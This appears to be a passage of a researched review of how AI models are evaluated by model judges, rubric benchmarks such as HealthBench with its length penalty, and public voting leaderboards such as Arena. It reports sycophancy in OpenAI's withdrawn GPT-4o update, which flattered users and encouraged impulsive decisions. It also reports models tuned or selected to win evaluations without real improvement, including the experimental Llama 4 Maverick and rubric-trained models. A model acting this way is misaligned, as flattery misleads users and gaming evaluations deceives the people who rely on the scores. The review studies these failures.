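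The measured correlations were that high or higher. For juries made of repeated verdicts from one model, Yang and colleagues estimated $\rho$ at 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 on LLMBar. The formula that assumes independent judges was typically off by about eight points on that dataset, while the formula that includes $\rho$ was off by less than one. The second formula had an advantage because the researchers estimated $\rho$ from the same votes they used it to predict. Juries of different models also did worse than independence would imply, at least when all the models received the same prompt.

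Judges can easily share a bias toward longer answers. For example, the 12 simulated annotators in Singhal and colleagues' training experiments all ran on OpenAI models, so their majority vote may have been about as biased as any one of them.

Yang and colleagues also had pairs of judges debate for up to three rounds. In one pairing of a weak judge with a strong one, accuracy rose by 32 points between the first round and the final verdict. But whenever the software could not read a first-round verdict, it recorded a vote for the first answer, and the researchers did not log how often this happened. Some of the gain could simply come from these default votes disappearing after the first round.

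### Giving the judge two equivalent answers

Some tests don't need human labels. If two answers are identical, the judge should call a tie. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, naming their measure after the signal a light sensor gives in complete darkness. They showed two Qwen judges the same good answer twice for each of 102 items from RewardBench 2. Neither judge ever named a winner, under either a neutral or a strict prompt.

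A judge that always declared a tie would also pass this test, so the researchers paired each good answer with a worse one of similar length. The two judges picked the good answer 82% and 87% of the time with the neutral prompt, but only 59% and 79% of the time with the strict prompt. A judge that passes on average can still be weak in one area. On a larger set of 485 items, another judge met the required averages, but with the strict prompt it picked the right answer in only 58 of 154 questions about following precise instructions.

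Identical answers are an easy case, since the judge only has to notice that the texts match. In a smaller, exploratory study, the researchers wrote 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same number of requirements on a checklist. Three judges that had declared ties on all 40 identical pairs of ordinary text differed widely on these new pairs. Llama-3.1-8B named a winner every time, and in 58 of the 60 pairs it chose the same position when the order of the answers was swapped. Qwen2.5-14B named a winner 99% of the time, choosing the same position in both orders for 32 pairs and the same answer for 27. Qwen2.5-32B named a winner only 26% of the time.

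Some of Qwen2.5-14B's 27 steady choices may not be mistakes, because answers that meet the same checklist can still differ in clarity. Usami and colleagues leave these pairs out of their main evidence because nobody had independently confirmed that the answers in each pair were equally good. A stricter prompt stopped Qwen2.5-32B from naming any false winners, but it also reduced how often the judge spotted an answer that met one more requirement, from 94% to 50%.

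Some reliability statistics need neither labels nor special pairs, but they can mislead. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) tests one of these, KR-20, which measures how consistently the items on a checklist separate strong answers from weak ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against ten items each. Its verdicts gave a KR-20 of 0.522, and the correct verdicts gave 0.523. In simulations, changing only how much the answers varied in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68, while the judge's error rate stayed the same.

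Comparing the judge's verdicts with the correct ones was far more informative. The judge was wrong on 4.7% of items, nearly always because it credited a point that the answer lacked. It credited 10.4% of missing points but overlooked only 0.1% of those present. This judge is lenient, which an overall agreement figure of 95% would not have shown.

### Two studies of legal writing

Legal reasoning is a harder test because the quality of an argument often has no answer key. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 analyse free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three model judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) then rated how thoroughly each step of the analysis matched the court's own reasoning. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.41 among the model judges and 0.09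 among the students. But each judge's rank correlation with the students' average score was only between 0.16 and 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges share a rating pattern of their own and can't replace human graders.

The students' low alpha exaggerates their disagreement. Their ratings fell within one point of each other 87% of the time, but nearly all the scores were 4 or 5 out of 5, which leaves little variation for alpha to measure. Similarly, when they marked whether each step was present, they agreed in 97% of cases, yet kappa was 0.14.

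Noisy human scores also limit how closely any judge can match them. By a standard formula, if individual raters have a reliability of 0.09, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of about 0.23. Even a judge that measured true quality perfectly would correlate with that average at only about $\sqrt{0.23}$, or 0.48. The formula fits these ratings only loosely, but compared with that limit, 0.33 seems a respectable result and 0.16 a poor one. The students and the judges also ranked the three prompts used to generate the analyses in the same order, so the judges were more useful for comparing prompts than for grading single answers.

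In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) obtained much better agreement on German law exams. Their judge, GPT-5.4-mini, had a reference solution and a detailed grading scheme. They checked it on 45 solutions: 15 by people working alone, 15 by people using a language model and 15 by models. Three people graded each solution without knowing who had written it. The judge's correlation with the human grades was 0.76, and kappa was 0.60. The solutions probably varied more in quality than Raina's, which all came from one model, and that makes a high correlation easier to reach.

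Nagl and colleagues also applied a substitution test, which a judge passes if it deviates from the human graders no more than they deviate from one another. Two judges from different providers passed, but the result applies only to human-written solutions. In a benchmark of language models, the solutions are written by models, so passing on students' work is not enough to justify using a judge to grade them.

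The standard for passing is also lower than it may sound. Nagl and colleagues cite a study by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' exams on a scale from 0 to 18. The highest and lowest grades for each exam differed by an average of 6.47 points. A judge as good as one of these graders can still fail a student whom another grader would have passed comfortably.

### Style and measured quality

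In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) compared judge scores with results on tests that have fixed correct answers, rather than with people's preferences. They combined 19 existing benchmarks, with about 152,000 items, into separate scores for world knowledge, instruction following and safety. The judge scores came from Arena-Hard, described earlier. The models being judged were all versions of Llama-3-8B, each trained on one of three sets of example conversations and then, in some cases, with DPO.

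| Training | Knowledge | Instructions | Safety | Judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Tulu + DPO | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie + DPO | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| UltraChat + DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |

The judge scored Magpie four times as high as Tulu, although Tulu did better on knowledge, instruction following and safety. DPO raised every judge score, but knowledge scores fell by one to two points and changes in instruction following were within the margin of error. Safety scores rose slightly in two cases and by five points for Magpie.

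Feuer and colleagues then introduced faults into the top-scoring model's answers. Changing one important fact in each answer cut the judge score by 13%. Compressing the answers, with an instruction to keep every factual claim, cut it by 63%, and a sarcastic tone cut it by 96%. One false statement may do limited damage to a long answer, but a penalty for brevity almost five times as large is hard to defend.

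They also asked four judges to rate style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness separately. Across models, style ratings correlated with the overall verdict at 0.999, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.73 for safety. This is weaker evidence than the results from planted faults, because a judge's overall preference for an answer may raise the style rating it gives.

Zheng and colleagues found something similar in 2023. Training a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about 3,000 selected conversations raised its MT-Bench score from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, but raised its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, only from 35.2 to 37.3.

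Later evidence is mixed. On JudgeBench, the best 2026 judges recognised wrong answers far more reliably than GPT-4o did, but the judges in Chen and colleagues' edit tests missed most changes to a scientific claim. Neither study repeated the comparison with measured knowledge and safety, and Feuer and colleagues warn against extending their results to every judge-based benchmark.

Judges can also do well on narrower tasks. In *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, four judges scored 250 answers with an alpha of 0.867, and the correlation with human ratings was 0.82. However, the sample was spread evenly over the scoring scale, which tends to raise correlations, and the annotators rated how appropriate one judge's verdicts were instead of grading the answers independently.

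### Where people reasonably disagree

All these comparisons treat a human label as the right answer. Usami and colleagues, citing work by Guerdan and others on "rating indeterminacy", point out that some pairs of answers have more than one defensible rating. For example, one reader may want a short reply and another may want the background. A judge that disagrees with a single label is therefore not necessarily wrong.

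One response is to measure how well people agree with each other and use that as a ceiling for the judges. Yang and colleagues found that the best judge on PandaLM had a kappa of 0.75 against a human ceiling of 0.92, which leaves clear room for improvement. On a set of technical support answers, the best judge reached 0.62 and people only 0.56. When people agree this little, their labels can't show whether a higher score would mean a better judge.

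When people's preferences really differ, the judge that agrees with them most often can also report the wrong win rate. Suppose that on every question, 60% of people prefer the new model's answer and 40% prefer the baseline's. A judge that always sides with the majority has the highest possible agreement with individual people, 60%, but reports a win rate of 100% instead of 60%. A judge that picks the new model at random 60% of the time agrees with people only 52% of the time, but its win rate is correct. A judge that returns probabilities, as AlpacaEval's does, could report 0.6 on each question and get the win rate right without choosing at random. To check whether it does, an evaluator needs several people's verdicts on each pair of answers, because a single majority label is the same for a 60–40 split and a unanimous choice.

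## Scoring against expert criteria with a charge for length

In rubric grading, experts write a list of criteria for each question, and a model judge checks an answer against each criterion separately instead of deciding which of two answers is better. One criterion might be that the answer tells someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. Readers who want different amounts of detail can still agree on whether it does that.

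OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, grades medical answers this way. It contains 5,000 conversations, and the tested model replies to the last message in each. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a similar benchmark in Chinese, reports that a typical HealthBench conversation has 11 criteria and that models generated most of the conversations.

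In 2026 OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, which has 525 tasks on consultations, documentation and medical research, taken from physicians' own conversations with chatbots. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, about a third come from physicians who were trying to expose weaknesses in the models, and the hardest conversations are overrepresented by a factor of 3.5. The score therefore doesn't estimate how well a model handles ordinary clinical questions.

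### From criteria to a score

Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Positive points reward something a good answer should contain, and negative points penalise a fault. A model grader decides only whether the answer meets each criterion, yes or no. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the calculation, which for conversation $i$ amounts to

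$$s_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,z_{ij}}{\sum_j \max(w_{ij}, 0)}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the value of criterion $j$, and $z_{ij}$ is 1 if the grader finds that the answer meets it and 0 if not. The denominator is the most points an answer could earn. The benchmark averages the scores over equally weighted conversations and reports the result on a scale from 0 to 100. The final average can't fall below zero, even though a single answer's score can.

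Suppose the chest pain question has four criteria: 10 points for telling the person to call an ambulance, 6 for explaining what to do while waiting, 4 for listing warning signs, and −8 for recommending a medicine dangerous for this patient. An answer that tells the person to call an ambulance and explains what to do while waiting earns 16 of the 20 possible points, or 80%. An answer that meets all three positive criteria but also recommends the medicine earns 12, or 60%.

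HealthBench originally used GPT-4.1 as its grader, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), while HealthBench Professional uses the newer GPT-5.4. Instructions to a grader must cover small questions of interpretation. For example, under a grading prompt in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), a study of disagreement between model judges and clinicians, an answer need not include every example that a criterion lists after "such as". Each grading decision is narrow enough that a physician can check it by reading the same answer and criterion.

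### Why longer answers still score higher

A rubric removes the direct comparison between a long answer and a short one, but each extra paragraph is another chance to meet a positive criterion. It can also introduce a mistake, though this is usually less likely. Suppose a paragraph of 500 characters has a 30% chance of earning 5 points and a 5% chance of losing 8. On average it adds 1.1 points. If the rubric's positive criteria total 40 points, that raises the score by an average of 2.75 on the 100-point scale, even though the paragraph usually earns nothing.

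Grader errors may add to the advantage of longer answers. A lenient grader, like the one in Zhu's study of science answers, sometimes credits points that are missing, and a longer answer contains more text that it could mistake for those points.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) measured the effect of length by asking two models for concise, ordinary or detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median answer grew from about 500 characters to 1,900, and Qwen3.8-Max's from about 820 to 2,500. Both models' rubric scores rose with length. The paper reports an increase of 0.058 per 1,000 characters, but notes that this figure includes changes in content, because a request for detail adds information as well as words.

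### The length-adjusted score

OpenAI's remedy is to subtract a fixed number of points for each extra character. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), a system card (the safety and test report that accompanies a model), describes the method. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its raw score. Longer answers lose points in proportion to the excess, and shorter ones gain points at the same rate:

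$$\text{adjusted} = \text{raw} - c \cdot \frac{L - 2000}{500}$$

where $L$ is the length in characters and $c$ is the charge per 500 characters. The charge is 1.47 points on HealthBench Professional and 2.99 on HealthBench. On two subsets of HealthBench it is very different. HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, has a charge of 3.92. HealthBench Consensus, which checks critical behaviours such as emergency referrals against 34 criteria that several physicians had validated, has a charge of only 0.20. Models already score about 95 on Consensus, so there is little left for a longer answer to gain.

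The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, has a raw score of 56.6 on HealthBench Professional and writes 2,894 characters on average. That is 894 characters over the limit, so the model loses 1.47 × 894/500 = 2.6 points, for an adjusted score of 54.0. On HealthBench, it averages only 1,514 characters and gains 2.9 points, which raises its score from 52.1 to 55.0. The evaluator adjusts each answer's score before averaging, as *InclusionMed* (2026) describes for HealthBench Professional, but using the average length gives the same result because the formula is linear.

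| | HealthBench: raw | Characters | Adjusted | Professional: raw | Characters | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 47.9 | 1,724 | 49.6 | 33.8 | 2,285 | 32.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 50.9 | 1,922 | 51.4 | 40.7 | 2,775 | 38.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | 50.7 | 1,567 | 53.3 | 46.8 | 2,920 | 44.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 52.1 | 1,514 | 55.0 | 56.6 | 2,894 | 54.0 |

Adjusting for length hardly changes Sol's lead over GPT-5.5 Instant on HealthBench Professional, which goes from 15.9 points to 15.6. On HealthBench, the adjustment increases Sol's lead from 1.2 points to 3.6, so two thirds of the reported improvement comes from Sol's shorter responses.

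Luna, the smaller of the two new models, improves on HealthBench only when the score includes the charge for length. OpenAI reports that Luna improved on GPT-5.5 Instant in every health evaluation, but Luna's raw HealthBench score is 0.2 points lower. Its responses earn nearly as many points with 18% fewer characters, which many readers would count as progress. Any charge above 0.28 points per 500 characters would put Luna ahead, so the exact rate isn't critical here.

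If nothing caps the bonus for short answers, an empty reply that earned no points and triggered no penalties would score 15.7 on HealthBench Hard, not far below the 20.2 that GPT-5.3 Instant scored with real answers. The empty reply would score lower if the rubric also deducted points for leaving out urgent advice.

### One rate for every model

OpenAI estimated the length penalties by running several of its own models at different verbosity settings and fitting a straight line to the effect of length on the score. Each penalty therefore roughly cancels the average gain from writing more, but a model that adds unusually useful detail can still raise its adjusted score. In the earlier example, a 500-character paragraph that raised the unadjusted score by 2.75 points would raise the adjusted score on HealthBench Professional, where the penalty is 1.47 points, but lower it on HealthBench, where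 the penalty is 2.99.

Raising the 2,000-character limit to 3,000 would add 2.94 points to every model's score on HealthBench Professional and leave the gaps between models unchanged. The penalty rate does affect the gaps, and it is based only on OpenAI's models. Another developer's model may gain more or less from the same extra length. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* has the same problem, because it estimates the effect of length on two models and applies it to ten. It calls the result a sensitivity analysis and says the adjustment doesn't remove the influence of length.

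The length-controlled win rate estimates the effect of length separately for each model, relative to a baseline's answers, which makes it more flexible than a fixed charge but harder to check. With a fixed charge, anyone who knows the raw score and the mean length can recalculate the adjusted score at a different rate, and no baseline model is needed. Like the regression behind the length-controlled win rate, though, the charge probably removes some credit for useful content, because OpenAI's verbosity settings presumably changed what its models included as well as how many words they used.

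A linear penalty is also a crude model of how length affects quality. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, object that the penalty applies equally to filler and to references, caveats or warnings about a patient's other conditions. They suggest asking clinicians to judge how quality changes with length, testing whether the effect levels off, and exempting references that make an answer easier to verify. The objection is reasonable, though they had a stake in it. Both work for TietAI, which makes the medical system they tested, and that system's answers had averaged more than 4,000 characters.

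An evaluator could instead ask the grader whether the length suits the situation. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) does this for conversations between patients and a health assistant. Its lowest grade covers answers so wordy that they obscure important information or so brief that they seem dismissive. Unlike a character count, this method can distinguish a necessary warning from filler, but it relies on the same kind of judgement that length bias distorts.

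### Shorter answers and different graders

Cruz and Rey-Blanco also tried shortening their system's answers by telling it to cut filler, keep doses, thresholds and warning signs, and stay within 3,000 characters. Average length fell from 4,383 characters to 2,789. The HealthBench Professional score rose from 61.7 to 62.7 with GPT-5.4 as the grader, but fell from 67.7 to 65.9 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

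They take the GPT-5.4 result as a sign that the cuts preserved the clinical content. But if that score includes the length charge, as their account implies, the raw score must have fallen by about 3.6 points, because cutting 1,594 characters reduces the charge by about 4.7 points and the score rose by only 1.1. Both graders would then have found fewer of the required points in the shorter answers. Neither change is large next to the sampling error, which Cruz and Rey-Blanco estimate at about 2.3 points for a single score, although comparing the same questions should reduce it somewhat.

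Changing the grader moved the shorter version's score by about three points, more than shortening the answers did. Cruz and Rey-Blanco recommend using several graders and having clinicians grade some of the answers as a check. They also found that the score depended on how the testing software presented the task. In 115 of the 525 tasks, the user sends at least one follow-up message. Passing the whole conversation instead of only the last message raised the same system's score by about six points.

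### Comparing scores from different developers

When OpenAI introduced HealthBench Professional, its ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0. Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* lists the other models' scores: 48.1 for the ordinary GPT-5.4, 47.0 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, 43.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36.1 for xAI's Grok 4.2. Physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. They may have left out helpful information, or the rubrics may reward points that a competent doctor wouldn't bother to write to a colleague, but the score doesn't show which.

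Newer models have passed that mark. The software company Vellum lists length-adjusted scores of 63.4 for GPT-6 Astra, 60.9 for Claude Fable 5, 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 56.6 for Claude Fable 5.1. However, the 60.5 belongs to an earlier version of Sol than the one that scored 54.0 in the August system card. Astra's 63.4 dates from its launch, and OpenAI revised the model's HealthBench values on 22 September to correct a misconfigured test, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

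LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional*, a page that tracks scores on the benchmark, labels GPT-5.6 Sol's result as following OpenAI's official scoring approach. A result from another developer is comparable only if it uses the same grader, length penalty and way of passing on the conversation. Even within one table, the adjusted score alone doesn't explain why Fable 5.1 scored 4.3 points below Fable 5. Its answers could have been worse, or they could have been about 1,460 characters longer. Publishing the raw score and mean length beside the adjusted score, as OpenAI did in August, lets readers tell which.

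KMed-31B, a medical model from the Korean company Naver, illustrates why a raw score alone isn't enough either. It learned partly from a judge that graded its answers against rubrics. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) reports a raw score of 51.5 on HealthBench Hard, up from 23.8 before this training and the highest of any model compared, including commercial ones. That ranking isn't adjusted for length, so part of the lead could come from longer answers.

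### What a rubric leaves out

A rubric gives no credit for a correct and useful point that its writers didn't think of, and it penalizes an error they didn't foresee only if the error breaks one of the listed criteria. Training on rubrics can also raise the rubric score while other abilities decline. *KMed-31B Technical Report* cites an earlier project, ConRub-Med, in which such training raised a model's HealthBench Hard score from 9.5 to 33.2 but lowered its score on a test of medical knowledge from 22.4 to 17.6.

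Adding up points also lets an answer's strengths make up for a serious omission. In the chest pain example, an answer that only tells the person to call an ambulance earns 10 of 20 points, and so does one that explains what to do while waiting and lists the warning signs but never mentions calling an ambulance. *ClinConsensus* describes HealthBench's scoring as compensatory for this reason and instead requires an answer to meet a coverage threshold. An evaluator concerned with safety would want to report the missing ambulance advice separately, whatever the total.

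HealthBench grades written replies but doesn't track what patients or doctors do with them. A reply can meet every criterion and still confuse the person who asked, or arrive after they have made a decision. Cruz and Rey-Blanco accept that their own system's high score is technical evidence and no substitute for clinical trials or studies of patient outcomes.

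## Evidence from public votes and released products

The preference for long, well-formatted answers may be specific to model judges, or people may share it. The largest public test comes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena), the blind-voting website that Dubois and colleagues used to check the LC win rate. The site fits the Bradley-Terry formula to all the votes to estimate each model's strength. The estimate accounts for the strength of the model's opponents, so being compared with weak models doesn't raise it.

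### Adding style to the regression

In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, asked why GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. Their method, style control, adds features of the two answers to the regression:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma^\top z\big)$$

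Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models. The vector $z$ holds four differences between their answers: length in tokens, and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The weights $\gamma$ measure how much each difference affects votes. The regression estimates the strengths and weights together, and the leaderboard ranks models by strength alone.

The length feature divides the difference by the sum:

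$$z_{\text{length}} = \frac{\text{len}(A) - \text{len}(B)}{\text{len}(A) + \text{len}(B)}$$

Comparing a 520-token answer with a 500-token one gives 0.02, while comparing a 40-token answer with a 20-token one gives 0.33, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. AlpacaEval's regression would treat the two pairs alike because it divides the difference by a standard deviation taken over all the questions.

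Style control also uses one length weight for all models, whereas AlpacaEval fits a separate coefficient for each. Suppose the weight is 0.6 and two models are equally strong, but one always writes answers twice as long as the other's. The longer answers then win $\sigma(0.2)$, or 55%, of the votes. Without style control, the regression would place the model with longer answers about 35 points ahead on Arena's Elo scale, where a 100-point lead means winning 64% of votes.

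Length was the dominant style feature in Arena votes, and formatting had a secondary effect. In Soumik's edited pairs, formatting affected four of five model judges more than length did. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Soumik tried to hold the content fixed, while longer answers on Arena often contain more content.

Style influenced human votes enough to change which models ranked highest. When the rankings controlled for style, GPT-4o-mini and xAI's Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On the harder questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first with the version of GPT-4o then used in ChatGPT.

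Li and colleagues warn that their data are observational. A model that reasons step by step, for example, writes a longer answer and is also more likely to get it right. As with AlpacaEval's regression, the length weight may therefore include some of the benefit of better content. They hoped to run randomised trials to measure the effect of length alone.

Style control began as an optional view and later became the default for ordinary chat. The default must have changed by 26 August 2025, when Arena exempted its search leaderboard from style control. Arena returned that leaderboard to plain Bradley-Terry because style seemed to affect search answers differently. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, which starts in July 2025, has no entry for the change of default. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* lists style control as the default view of the text ranking in October 2026.

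Arena has since used the same technique on other biases. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of ordinary chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Voters in these comparisons were swayed by position, as model judges can be, and favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. In May, Arena added a term for each bias to the regression.

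### The same preference on a second platform

Arena's visitors choose to come and compare models, so they may not resemble other users. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that Scale AI, a data company, runs inside its own chat application. The application occasionally offers users who are already talking to one model a comparison with another. They can decline before seeing the answers. If they accept, they choose the left answer, the right answer, "both good" or "both bad". About 60% of participants had voted three times or fewer, and only 16% of the questions involved coding or reasoning.

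These users also favoured longer answers. The left-hand answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. If the side an answer appeared on made no difference, about 13% of these comparisons were ties and the longer answer won 77% of the rest. But 2,000 tokens is a very large gap, and the percentages are unadjusted, so they also reflect any useful material in the longer answers.

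Scale's regression controls for length, formatting and loading time. The table gives ranks from September 2025 with no style control, with each control alone and with all three. A model's rank is one plus the number of models clearly ahead of it, so several models can share a rank.

| | None | Length | Formatting | Loading time | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
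| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 11 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13 | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |

Controlling for length pushed the two Gemini models down, because they wrote the longest answers. OpenAI's o3 gained from the formatting control. Its answers often lacked the markup that the application displays as headings and lists, and it had been losing votes partly for that reason.

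Users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that users took the wait as a sign of careful thought. The extra time may also have produced better answers, in which case controlling for loading time would understate the slower models' quality. The thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1, which reasons before replying, dropped from second to seventh when the regression controlled only for loading time. Thinking versions of Claude beat the ordinary ones on difficult questions, but few questions were difficult.

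Users and model judges therefore both prefer longer answers, but their preferences differ in other ways. In September 2026 Arena reported that model judges pick their own answers 70% more often than people pick those answers. For example, if people picked a model's answers 40% of the time, that model as judge would pick them 68% of the time.

### Tone and emoji

Voters also respond to tone. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues (2025) added emoji count and tone to Arena's regression. They instructed Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate the tone of each model's replies, regardless of subject, on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive.

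Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except plain negative. Very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to people who ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. With the new controls, xAI's enthusiastic Grok-3 dropped in the ranking and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

These data are also observational, and friendlier answers may be better in other ways. People may also want a chatbot to be cheerful. Even so, the effect of tone matters to anyone who reads the leaderboard as a ranking of knowledge or accuracy, especially since a developer can change a model's tone without improving either.

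### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open model, but Arena's leaderboard listed a different version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. After users raised questions, the platform, then called LMArena, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the experimental version was customised "to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, added the publicly released version to the site and tightened its rules.

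When Arena controlled for tone, emoji and formatting, the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, so its style had helped it win votes. Those controls can't measure how much of its score came from the tuning. Llama 4 Maverick later came last of 13 models on Scale's leaderboard before style control, but that result doesn't isolate the effect of the tuning either, because the voters were different and several of the other models were newer.

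Under the current rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer that wants a score on the leaderboard before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release. If the two differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the model again. This prevents a repeat of the Maverick substitution, but a developer can still tune a model to voters' taste and release it.

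### Choosing the best of many private versions

Developers can also test several unreleased versions on Arena and publish the one that scores best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before Llama 4's release.

Picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates the winner's strength. If 27 versions of a model are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues used simulations and tests on Arena to argue that developers can game the ranking this way.

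LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that a simulation showing gains of more than 100 points used an arbitrary amount of variation between versions. LMArena estimates that the gain is about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. An 11-point lead over an otherwise equal model corresponds to winning 51.6% of votes instead of 50%. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of Singh's co-authors worked at Cohere, which submits models to it.

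LMArena is right that new votes correct for luck, but they don't correct for voters' tastes. If one of the 27 versions is more flattering or looks more thorough, the developer will find it through testing, and new voters will probably like it too. LMArena considers it a benefit that the site helps developers find their best models. That is fair if "best" means the version voters like most, but repeated testing can also select for features that voters overvalue.

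Access to the site's data may help developers more than repeated testing does. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. In an experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, and its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena points out that Arena-Hard uses a model judge, so the result doesn't measure the effect on Arena's human votes. The result does suggest that training on questions and answers similar to a test's can double a model's win rate when another model is the judge.

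Arena adopted some of the proposed reforms. Since September 2025, it has marked a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. It also keeps a public list of models retired from comparisons. However, Singh and colleagues also asked it to publish every private score and suggested a limit of three versions at a time. Arena still lets developers test multiple versions, gives them the results privately and shares conversation data to help them improve their models.

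### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Leaderboard rules can't prevent a company from tuning its main product to user feedback. OpenAI completed an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained what happened in the posts *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

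The update combined several changes, including newer data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. User ratings probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolated the ratings, so how much they contributed is uncertain.

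Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their behaviour with that of people using the old one, and the users with the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who talk to each model at length before release, said its behaviour felt slightly off. They were mostly concerned about tone and style and did not identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process.

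OpenAI trusted favourable numbers over a vague objection from experts, and later called this the wrong decision. After the launch, it first changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, then restored the previous version. In its first post, OpenAI also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. An agreeable reply can please someone at once, while any harm appears only later, for instance when that person acts on bad advice.

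The company said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when test scores and user comparisons looked good. It also promised to give expert testing more weight, add evaluations for sycophancy, and let volunteers try some new versions before general release. Under the new policy, the testers' unease could have stopped the April update, but only if someone had decided that it outweighed the scores and comparisons.

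This case is stronger evidence than a laboratory result would be that a model can please users and still be a worse product, because the users were real and the developer reversed its own decision. It can't establish how often this happens. The fault was obvious enough for the public to notice within days, but a subtler one might have stayed in the product. Companies also rarely publish such accounts of updates that went well. Estimating a rate would require a full list of launches, the evidence that supported each one, and a later check of each for harm by the same standard.

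### Votes and factual accuracy in 2026

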